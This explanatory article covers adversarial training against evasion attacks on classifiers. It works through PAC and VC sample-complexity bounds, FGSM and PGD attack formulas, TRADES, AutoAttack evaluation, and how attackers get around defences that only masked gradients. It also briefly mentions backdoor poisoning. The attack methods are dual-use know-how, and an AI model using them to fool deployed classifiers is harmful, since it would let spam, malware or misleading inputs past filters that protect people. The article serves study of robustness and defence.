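# Adversarial training against evasion attacks and its sample requirements in learning theory

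## Evasion attacks and the learning theory needed to study them

An evasion attack is a change that an adversary makes to an input to make a trained classifier mislabel it. For example, a spammer might reword an email until the filter lets it through, or someone might alter the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference but an image classifier names the wrong object. Researchers often call such an altered input an adversarial example.

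In a poisoning attack, unlike an evasion attack, the adversary tampers with the training data to corrupt what the model learns. For instance, a poisoner might plant a backdoor, which makes the trained network give a label of the poisoner's choice to any input carrying a certain mark and behave normally otherwise. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) classify attacks by what the adversary can reach, calling attacks on test data evasion and attacks on training data poisoning.

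Adversarial training, a common defence against evasion attacks, trains the classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels. How much data a learner needs to become robust in this way is a question for learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, considers this one of the area's fundamental problems.

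### From spam filters to neural networks

The early work was about spam. A linear spam filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and compares the total with a threshold. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data miner's actions don't affect the data. This is plainly false of spam and fraud. Dalvi and colleagues modelled classification as a game and computed the classifier that does best against the adversary's best strategy. In their spam experiments, it greatly outperformed a classifier trained in the usual way.

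Their adversary knew the classifier perfectly. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and studied an attacker who has to reverse-engineer the filter. They also defined the cost of an attack as a weighted sum of the sizes of the changes to the message's features.

Attacking a linear filter is simple, since the attacker can target the words with the largest weights. Biggio and Roli recount that by 2010 defenders had begun to train filters with more even weights, so that a spammer would have to change more words. Many also hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, but only 0.025% of the malicious files evaded it. They attributed its robustness to the nonlinearity.

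That was a mistake, because their attack suited linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) presented an attack for nonlinear ones. Most classifiers compute a score g(x) and call x malicious when the score is positive. The gradient of g gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, so the attacker takes a small step in the opposite direction, moves the input back to the edge of the allowed region if it has changed too much, and repeats. On PDF files, where each feature was the count of some keyword, adding 5 to 10 keywords was enough to evade a linear support vector machine almost every time. Neural networks at first looked much harder to fool because their score was nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the attacker no useful direction. The attack worked on the networks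 too once it was changed to also move inputs toward regions dense with legitimate files.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer, and the changes they found were nearly invisible. Such changes could make AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label a range of correctly recognised photographs "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" and found that many examples built against one network also fooled others, including networks trained on separate data.

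Accounts differ on who first identified evasion attacks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with the first empirical observation. Biggio and Roli, who helped develop the 2013 gradient attack, date the field to the 2004 spam papers. Both accounts can be right, since the first concerns neural networks and the second concerns classifiers in general.

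### The perturbation set and the budget

Any proof about evasion has to specify what the adversary may do. This is usually done with a perturbation set U(x), which contains every input the adversary may turn x into. Often U(x) is a ball around x, and its radius ρ is the adversary's budget, the largest change allowed.

For images, U(x) is commonly an ℓ∞ ball. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel, so U(x) contains every image that differs from x by at most ρ at each pixel. These images look similar to a person, but there can be a huge number of them. For a 28 × 28 grey-scale image with pixel values from 0 to 255 and ρ = 8, each of the 784 pixels can take up to 17 values, so U(x) can contain as many as 17^784 images, a number with 965 digits.

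The other standard example uses {0,1}^n, the set of all strings of n bits. An email can be represented as such a string, with each bit recording whether a certain word occurs in it. The budget ρ is now the maximum number of bits the adversary may flip, which is the number of words the spammer may add or remove. With n = 100 and ρ = 2, U(x) contains 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 strings, including x itself.

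U(x) need not be a ball. Biggio and colleagues let the adversary increase a PDF's keyword counts but not decrease them, because adding an object to a PDF is easy while removing one tends to break the file. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, allows any non-empty set. If U(x) contains only x, the adversary cannot change the input and the problem is ordinary learning.

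Biggio and Roli argue that a real attacker with a budget of ρ would use all of it and pick the point in U(x) that the classifier gets wrong with the most confidence, rather than look for the smallest change that works. They therefore recommend measuring accuracy over a range of budgets, though small changes are a good way to measure how sensitive a classifier is. Informally, a classifier is robust at x if no point of U(x) makes it err.

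### PAC learning

The standard framework for studying how many training examples a learner needs is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Its basic form has no adversary.

Suppose every input x has a true label c(x), either 0 or 1. The function c is called the target concept. Inputs come from a probability distribution D, which the learner does not know. The learner receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from D, and outputs a hypothesis h, a rule that assigns a label to every input. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a fresh input x drawn from D.

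A finite sample cannot guarantee zero error, so the framework has two tolerances. The target error ε is the largest error the hypothesis may have ("approximately correct"). The failure probability δ allows for the chance that the random sample is unrepresentative ("probably"). The sample complexity is the number of random labelled examples that suffices for error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

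The learner must also restrict the functions it considers. If every function were a candidate, a rule that memorised the sample and guessed elsewhere would fit the sample perfectly but be useless on new data. The learner therefore chooses from a fixed hypothesis class H, such as all linear classifiers. The obvious method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the member of H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

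In the realizable setting, some member of H has zero error, so ERM can always find a hypothesis that fits the whole sample. The agnostic setting drops the zero-error assumption, so labels may be noisy or H may be too simple. The learner's error only has to be within ε of the error of the best member of H. If that member errs on 7% of inputs and ε is 0.05, an error of 12% is good enough.

A proper learner, such as ERM, must output a member of H, while an improper learner may also output classifiers outside H. One example is a majority vote over several members of H, since a vote among three linear classifiers is usually not linear. Gourdeau notes that in ordinary learning, allowing improper learning has little effect on the number of examples needed, though it can affect computing time. For example, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can properly learn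 formulas made of three ANDs joined by OR, but an efficient algorithm can learn them if it may output a formula from a certain larger class.

PAC guarantees are distribution-free, meaning they hold for every distribution D, provided that training and test examples both come from D. An evasion attack violates this condition because the adversary chooses the test input instead of drawing it from D.

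### VC dimension

The number of examples needed depends on how rich H is. Counting the classifiers in H works only if H is finite, and even the class of linear classifiers in the plane is infinite. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of points that H can shatter, meaning label in every possible way.

In the class of thresholds on a line, each hypothesis has a cut-off a and labels x with 1 if x ≥ a and 0 otherwise. A single point can get either label, depending on which side of it the cut-off falls. With two points, no threshold labels the left one 1 and the right one 0. So d = 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds.

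Now take linear classifiers in the plane, each of which draws a straight line and labels one side 1 and the other 0. Put three points at the corners of a triangle. There are eight ways to label them, and a line exists for each. Four points always defeat the class:

- If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from all of them.
- If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can put one pair of opposite corners on one side and the other pair on the other side.
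- If three or more of the points lie on one line, a middle point cannot get a label different from both its neighbours.

Hence d = 3. In n dimensions the same class has d = n + 1.

A small d also limits how the class can label large samples. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension 3 can label 100 points in at most 166,751 of the 2^100 possible ways. If a hypothesis from such a limited class fits a large sample, the fit is unlikely to be due to luck.

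### The classical bounds

Up to a constant factor, the sample complexity is (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. The general upper bound for ERM in the realizable setting, due to Vapnik and to Blumer and colleagues, multiplies d by an extra log(1/ε). Gourdeau credits Hanneke (2016) with removing that factor by using a majority vote, which is an improper learner. Lower bounds match the realizable formula, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. A class with infinite d has no distribution-free guarantee. Montasser summarizes the classical position as saying that H is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and that ERM is enough to learn it.

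For a finite class the argument is short enough to give in full. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With |H| hypotheses in the class, the chance that any bad one survives the whole sample is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

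m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Suppose a spam rule has the form "flag the message if it contains all the words on this list", with the list taken from a vocabulary of 100 words. There are 2^100 (roughly 10^30) possible lists, and the VC dimension of the class is 100. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so m = (69.3 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 1,480 messages. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises m only to about 1,570, but halving the allowed error ε doubles m.

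If no rule of this form is perfect, the learner is in the agnostic setting, where one mistake no longer eliminates a hypothesis. The learner must instead estimate error rates closely enough to tell a good rule from a slightly worse one. The precision of these estimates improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the number of messages needed grows with 1/ε². Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every rule at once gives m = (2/ε²)·ln(2|H|/δ), or about 59,700 messages for the same ε and δ.

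### Why ordinary ERM gives no guarantee about perturbed points

All of these bounds concern the error on inputs drawn from D. A hypothesis that satisfies them can still be wrong on inputs that D rarely or never produces, and an adversary can supply those inputs.

As an extreme example, suppose inputs are strings of 100 bits, the true label is the majority bit, and D produces only two strings, all zeros and all ones, each half the time. The rule "copy the first bit" and the true majority rule both have zero error under D. If H contains both, ERM may return either one, and more data will not help because every further example is one of the same two strings. But an adversary can make the first-bit rule wrong on every input by flipping a single bit, while the majority rule remains correct after any 49 flips.

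A distribution spread over all inputs, unlike this D, would expose such a rule, but a low error rate would still not make a hypothesis safe from evasion. Suppose the inputs are strings of 127 bits, all equally likely. The Hamming code, a set of strings used in error correction, contains one in 128 of them, and every other string is a single bit flip away from a member of the code. A hypothesis that is wrong exactly on the code has an error rate of 0.8%, but an adversary who can flip one bit can turn any input into one that the hypothesis gets wrong.

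Trained networks need not be as vulnerable as these constructions, but Szegedy and colleagues also found networks that were accurate on ordinary images and failed on slightly perturbed ones. Two of their small networks for handwritten digits made no errors on the training images and misclassified about 1.6% of test images. Perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced their accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger change, caused no errors in either network. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable, 51% were still classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input seldom finds. Random examples from D are therefore a poor way to discover them, and a learner given only such examples has little evidence that they exist.

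Biggio and colleagues had given much the same diagnosis for malware detectors. They argued that where data are scarce, minimising the risk hardly constrains the classifier's score, and a finite training set provides little evidence about the score's shape. One remedy they listed was adding the generated attack samples to the training set, though this would probably cause more false alarms.

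## How adversarial training works

Since random examples seldom reveal the errors that an adversary can exploit, adversarial training searches for them. In its simplest form the method is a loop:

1. Fit a classifier to the labelled training set.
2. For each training example x with label y, search the perturbation set U(x) for a counterexample, which is a point z that the current classifier labels wrongly.
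3. Add each z to the training set with the label y.
4. Fit the classifier again and go back to step 2, until the search finds nothing more or the computing time runs out.

Each round needs a new search, because refitting moves the classifier's decision boundary and can create errors where there were none before.

In step 3, a simple rule copies the label of the nearby point x to z, without anyone inspecting z. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compares the method to active learning, with this rule replacing the person who labels the points chosen by the learner. The rule is safe only if no change within the budget ρ alters the true label.

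Refitting a large neural network from scratch after every search would take too long, so adversarial training runs the search inside each training step. In a normal step, the training program takes a batch of, say, 128 examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. With the search inside this step, the attacked points are always computed against the current network.

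Variants differ in how they use the attacked points. The loop above adds them to the training set, which keeps growing, and many of the old counterexamples soon stop fooling the network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead replace every clean input in the batch with its attacked version, update the network and discard the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues use both versions and minimise the average of the two losses. A later method called TRADES also combines a clean loss with a robust one, but its robust term compares the network's outputs at x and z with each other.

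### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues express the aim of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. The problem is

min_θ E[ max_{z ∈ U(x)} L(θ, z, y) ],

where E is the average over examples (x, y) drawn from D. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the point of U(x) with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for parameters that keep even this highest loss small.

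A learner has only m training examples, so in practice it works with their average. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, write this version as

min_θ (1/m) Σᵢ max_{zᵢ ∈ U(xᵢ)} L(θ, zᵢ, yᵢ).

In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) regards practical adversarial training as a heuristic for robust empirical risk minimisation, a view that needs to be examined separately.

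The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Counting errors would be closer to the real goal, but most small changes to θ leave the count unchanged, so it has no useful gradient. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that minimising the count is NP-hard in general even when ρ = 0, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known.

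If the highest loss in U(x) is small enough, no allowed attack on x can succeed. But this guarantee requires the true maximum, and a network's loss can have many local maxima in U(x). Mądry and colleagues therefore ran their search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, but for any one image the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that a single gradient-based search usually finds about as high a loss as many such searches would. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

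The outer problem has a similar gap. The training program finds z, treats it as fixed, and takes an ordinary gradient step in θ, although the worst z changes with θ. Danskin's theorem implies that this step goes in the right direction if z is an exact maximiser and the loss is continuously differentiable. Neither condition holds for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained. They justify the step empirically, by showing that the loss on attacked training points fell steadily during training.

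### FGSM and projected gradient descent

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, with the parameters held fixed. Each component of this gradient tells whether raising that pixel would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

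z = x + ρ · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this attack with ρ = 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

FGSM looks at the gradient only once, at x, and the gradient may be quite different a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

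1. Start at a random point z⁰ of U(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point zᵗ.
3. Move each pixel by a step size α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. If the result lies outside U(x), project it back to the nearest point of U(x).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, K.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, the update is

zᵗ⁺¹ = Π_{U(x)}( zᵗ + α · sign(∇_z L(θ, zᵗ, y)) ).

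For an ℓ∞ ball the projection is simple, because it just clips each pixel to the range from ρ below its original value to ρ above it. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and ρ = 8. For photographs, Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 steps of size α = 2. If the random start puts the pixel at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. It remains there unless the gradient changes sign. (The name speaks of descent although the attack climbs, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

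The computation an attack requires is easiest to measure in gradient computations, each a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs one per example in each update. Training on the FGSM version of the example takes two, one for the attack and one for the parameters, and PGD with K steps takes K + 1. That makes 8 for the photographs and 41 for MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ρ = 0.3. Zhang and colleagues report a typical slowdown of more than ten times.

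### A worked linear example

In a linear classifier the worst attack has an exact formula. Let the classifier answer +1 if w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative, and write the labels y as +1 and −1 too. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the answer is right. If the adversary changes each coordinate of x by at most ρ, the most it can do to coordinate i is to lower the margin by ρ|wᵢ|. It can do this to all coordinates at once, so the worst attack lowers the margin by exactly

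ρ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ρ‖w‖₁.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), and the input x = (1, 0.5, 0) has label y = +1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, and ‖w‖₁ = 3.5. With ρ = 0.3, the worst-case margin is 1.5 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 0.45, so the classifier is still right everywhere in U(x). With ρ = 0.5, it is 1.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = −0.25, so the attack succeeds. FGSM finds the worst point for ρ = 0.5, z = (0.5, 1, −0.5), in its single step. The smallest budget that brings the margin to zero is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43.

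The model now trains on z, using the loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the two-class form of cross-entropy, and a learning rate of 1. A gradient step adds y·z/(1 + e^(margin)) to w. The margin at z is −0.25, so the multiplier on y·z is about 0.56 and the new weights are about (2.28, −0.44, 0.22). The margin at x rises to 2.06 and ‖w‖₁ falls to 2.94. The worst margin at ρ = 0.5 is now 2.06 − 1.47 = 0.59, which is positive, so after one update no attack within the budget works on this example.

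A step on the clean point x with the same learning rate would have given the weights (2.18, −0.91, 0.5) and left the worst margin at −0.07. The clean step is small because x already has a comfortable margin. It also leaves the third weight at 0.5 because the third coordinate of x is zero. That weight doesn't affect the output at x, but the adversary can exploit it by changing the third coordinate. The adversarial step cuts this weight by more than half.

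For linear classifiers, one can skip the search and put the formula straight into the loss, which becomes ln(1 + e^(ρ‖w‖₁ − y(w·x))). This resembles ℓ₁ weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep weights small. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the adversarial penalty fades once the margin is large because it is inside the loss, whereas weight decay continues to apply. When they tried ℓ₁ weight decay on the first layer of an MNIST network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large for the network to fit the training set, although adversarial training with ρ = 0.25 worked well. Bertolace and colleagues also avoid the search by training with a loss that requires a large enough margin, and they report results on MNIST and photographs comparable to those of established methods.

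The formula also explains why linear classifiers with many inputs are fragile. If the average size of a weight is a, the attack lowers the margin by ρ·a·n, which grows with the number of inputs n even though no input changes by more than ρ. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell images of 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under attack with ρ = 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by working out exactly where a network's output bends along a line. It bent more often in the FGSM direction than in a random one, contrary to the linear explanation. FGSM can still find errors in such a network, but its one long step relies on a poor linear approximation.

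Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget fit the narrow set of points that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. With a small budget, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same points as PGD, so FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against. Training against PGD failed for very small networks, which assigned every image to the same class even though they could learn the task from clean images.

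### Why random noise is a weak substitute

Training on random points of U(x) would take much less computation than searching for points the classifier gets wrong, but random changes mostly cancel out. In the linear example with ρ = 0.5, suppose each of the three coordinates moves up or down by 0.5 at random. Only one of the eight combinations makes the classifier err, so on average seven out of eight noisy copies are not counterexamples.

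As the number of inputs grows, a random change becomes very unlikely to come close to the worst attack. If all n weights have the same size a, randomly changing each input by ±ρ typically alters the margin by ρ·a·√n, while the worst attack lowers it by ρ·a·n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the worst attack therefore changes the margin 28 times as much as a typical random change. About half of the random changes raise the margin, which makes the example easier to classify.

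Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on MNIST with ρ = 0.25. They trained networks with two kinds of noise and with FGSM examples, then attacked each with FGSM:

| Training | Error under FGSM attack |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.4% |
| Random change of +ρ or −ρ to each pixel | 86.2% |
| Random change between −ρ and +ρ to each pixel | 90.4% |
| FGSM examples mixed with clean images | 17.9% |

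Noise made practically no difference. The 17.9% makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because training and testing used the same weak attack, but that can't explain such a large difference from the results with noise.

### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues started by writing the robust error as the sum of two probabilities. The natural error is the probability that the classifier mislabels x itself, and the boundary error is the probability that it labels x correctly but labels some point in U(x) differently.

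They also give an extreme example of how the two can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label switches at intervals of ρ. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but an adversary can push any input across a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of only 50%. (In this example the adversary's change also alters the true label, and whether such a change should count as an attack depends on the definition of robust error.)

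TRADES lets the user choose how much weight to give each kind of error. It minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{z ∈ U(x)} L(f(x), f(z)),

where f(x) is the network's output at x, a probability for each class. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the outputs at x and z, whether or not the answer at x is right. Because it doesn't involve the label y, it can also make use of unlabelled inputs.

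The search for z also uses PGD, but to increase the difference between f(x) and f(z) instead of the ordinary loss. The difference is smallest at x, so its gradient there is zero, and the program must first add a tiny amount of random noise to x. After K PGD steps, it updates the parameters using the sum of the two terms.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight 1/λ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD:

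| Weight 1/λ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing the value from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 was a worse tradeoff, lowering clean accuracy by another 5 points and raising accuracy under attack by 6. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout.

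### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs x for which the classifier gives the right label at every point of U(x). Nobody can check every point of a large ball one by one, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for very simple networks. Researchers therefore attack the classifier and count the inputs that survive. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might break some of the survivors. (Certification methods instead prove that some inputs are safe, which gives a lower bound, often a very low one.)

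The bound on robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 10 points.

AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, is now the usual remedy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it to run without any tuning, since badly chosen settings often make an attack fail. It counts an input as broken if any one of the four succeeds:

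- Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ρ, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One climbs the cross-entropy, and the other a different loss built from the gaps between class scores.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's outputs and uses no gradients.

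For an input that withstands every attack, AutoAttack runs 1,900 iterations of its gradient-based attacks and 5,000 trials of Square Attack. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had claimed in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to every entry with the same budgets. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or 8 steps on the pixel scale from 0 to 255, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the best of which reaches 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

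### Defences that only hid gradients

Many of the failed defences left the counterexamples in place and only made them hard for a gradient-based attack to find, which is known as gradient masking. The same problem had already arisen unintentionally in the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, where the networks' scores were too flat to give the attack a direction to follow.

The scale of a network's class scores can be enough to mask its gradients. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers, but it pushes the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, and PGD makes no progress. Croce and Hein found something close to this in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. The cross-entropy attack reduced its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.2%. AutoAttack's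 second PGD loss avoids this problem by dividing one gap between scores by another, which cancels any common factor.

Other defences rounded the input to a few levels, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, or added randomness, which makes it noisy. Attackers can get around rounding by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and around randomness by averaging the gradient over many random runs. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues used such adapted attacks on seven recent defences that relied on obscured gradients. Zhang and colleagues list five of the results on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy fell to between 0% and 15%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

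Stronger attacks have also lowered the robust accuracy reported for adversarially trained networks, but by much less. AutoAttack reduced it from 47.0% to 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 56.4% to 53.1% for a TRADES network. The drop is probably small because training against PGD changes the labels the classifier gives inside U(x), which removes errors that a different attack could otherwise find. This depends on a good search for adversarial examples during training, since a network can learn to defeat a weak attack without becoming robust, as the failure of FGSM training shows.

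If an attack that uses no gradients lowers a network's accuracy more than PGD does, the network's gradients are probably misleading. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left a defence by Xiao and colleagues with 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best gradient-based attack left it with 32%. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 53% accuracy under Square Attack and 44% under the best gradient-based attack. Their MNIST network's accuracy was 2 points lower under Square Attack, so its gradients may not be fully reliable.

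RobustBench excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard attack reliably measures their robustness. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard. They also invite outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular entries, in case new defences become adapted to AutoAttack.

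## Two definitions of robust error

Adversarial training gives each perturbed point the label of the original point, which is wrong when the perturbation changes the true label. Researchers define robust error in two main ways, which differ in how they treat points whose true label changes.

The constant-in-the-ball loss of a hypothesis h on an example (x, y) is

1[∃z ∈ U(x): h(z) ≠ y].

It equals 1 if h gives any point of U(x) a label other than y, and 0 otherwise. The exact-in-the-ball loss instead compares h(z) with the true label of z itself:

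1[∃z ∈ U(x): h(z) ≠ c(z)].

Under either definition, the robust risk is the probability that a random example has a loss of 1. The two losses are equal whenever every point of U(x) has the true label y.

They differ near the true boundary. Suppose inputs are numbers, the true label is 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and ρ = 0.3. The point x = 0.1 has label 1, but U(x) runs from −0.2 to 0.4 and so contains points of both classes. Three hypotheses have the following losses at x:

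| Hypothesis | Constant-in-the-ball loss | Exact-in-the-ball loss |
|---|---|---|
| The true labelling c | 1 | 0 |
| Always answer 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer 1 if x ≥ 0.05, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

The true labelling has a constant-in-the-ball loss of 1 because it correctly labels points such as −0.1 as 0. A classifier that always answers 1 avoids that loss but mislabels every negative number.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort definitions by whether they compare h(z) with c(x), c(z) or h(x). The comparison with h(x), which TRADES also uses, only measures whether the attack changed the classifier's answer. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) defends keeping robustness separate from accuracy in this way. But, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out, a classifier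 that gives every input the same answer is perfectly consistent, however inaccurate it is. All three comparisons agree if h is right at x and no allowed change alters the true label.

### When a small change alters the true label

Suppose a message is spam exactly when it contains all three words on a list, every combination of words is equally likely, and the adversary can add or remove one word. One message in eight contains all three words, and three in eight contain exactly two. One change can alter the true label in both groups, so the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 50%. The rule "nothing is spam" has a risk of 12.5%, so a learner that minimises this risk would choose a useless filter over the correct one. Gourdeau proves that the same happens for a list of any length. For parity functions, whose label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, flipping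 one bit can always change the label, so the true function has a risk of 100%.

This also happens with images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST image of a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. To find such changes automatically, they looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original toward it. They asked people to label the results, and counted a change as successful if more than 70% of the labelers agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, 21% of the automatic changes succeeded. With a budget of 0.4, 37% of the automatic changes succeeded, as did 88% of those made by hand.

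Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a proof of robustness. For 87% of the test images, the proof guaranteed that the network would label the original correctly and give the same label to every point within 0.4 of it. On the altered images, the network's labels matched people's only 60% of the time for the automatic changes and 12% for the manual ones. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed constant-in-the-ball robustness, which requires the network to keep labeling an image as a 3 after it has become a 5.

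A smaller budget reduces the problem, but it also excludes larger changes that do not affect the label, such as a change of background. A better distance measure could in principle separate the two kinds of change, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classification itself. With such a distance, one could classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

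The definitions differ most when the adversary can turn any input into any other, so that U(x) is the whole space. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, a hypothesis then avoids loss on an example (x, y) only if it labels every input y, so the best hypothesis is the constant function that outputs the more common label. Under the exact definition, one error anywhere gives every example a loss of 1, so the learner must recover c exactly, even on inputs that never occur naturally.

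### What adversarial training needs to know

Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, adversarial training needs only the labels it already has. To check whether z is a counterexample, the program computes h(z) and compares it with y.

Under the exact definition, h(z) may be correct when it differs from y and wrong when it equals y. The learner therefore cannot compute its robust loss, even on the training set, unless a human annotator or one of the oracles that Gourdeau studies supplies c(z). Copying the label y to z can also add wrong labels to the training set. In the threshold example, it would add z = −0.1 with the label 1, although the correct label is 0.

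The constant-in-the-ball definition also extends easily to noisy labels, because y can be random. The exact definition needs a true labelling c, which may not exist. One substitute is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label and so has the lowest possible error. However, a learner doesn't usually know the Bayes classifier.

These practical advantages help explain why the constant-in-the-ball definition is more widely used, as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) note in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*. They use the exact definition themselves because many of their inputs lie near the decision boundary, where matching the true labels matters more than keeping predictions stable.

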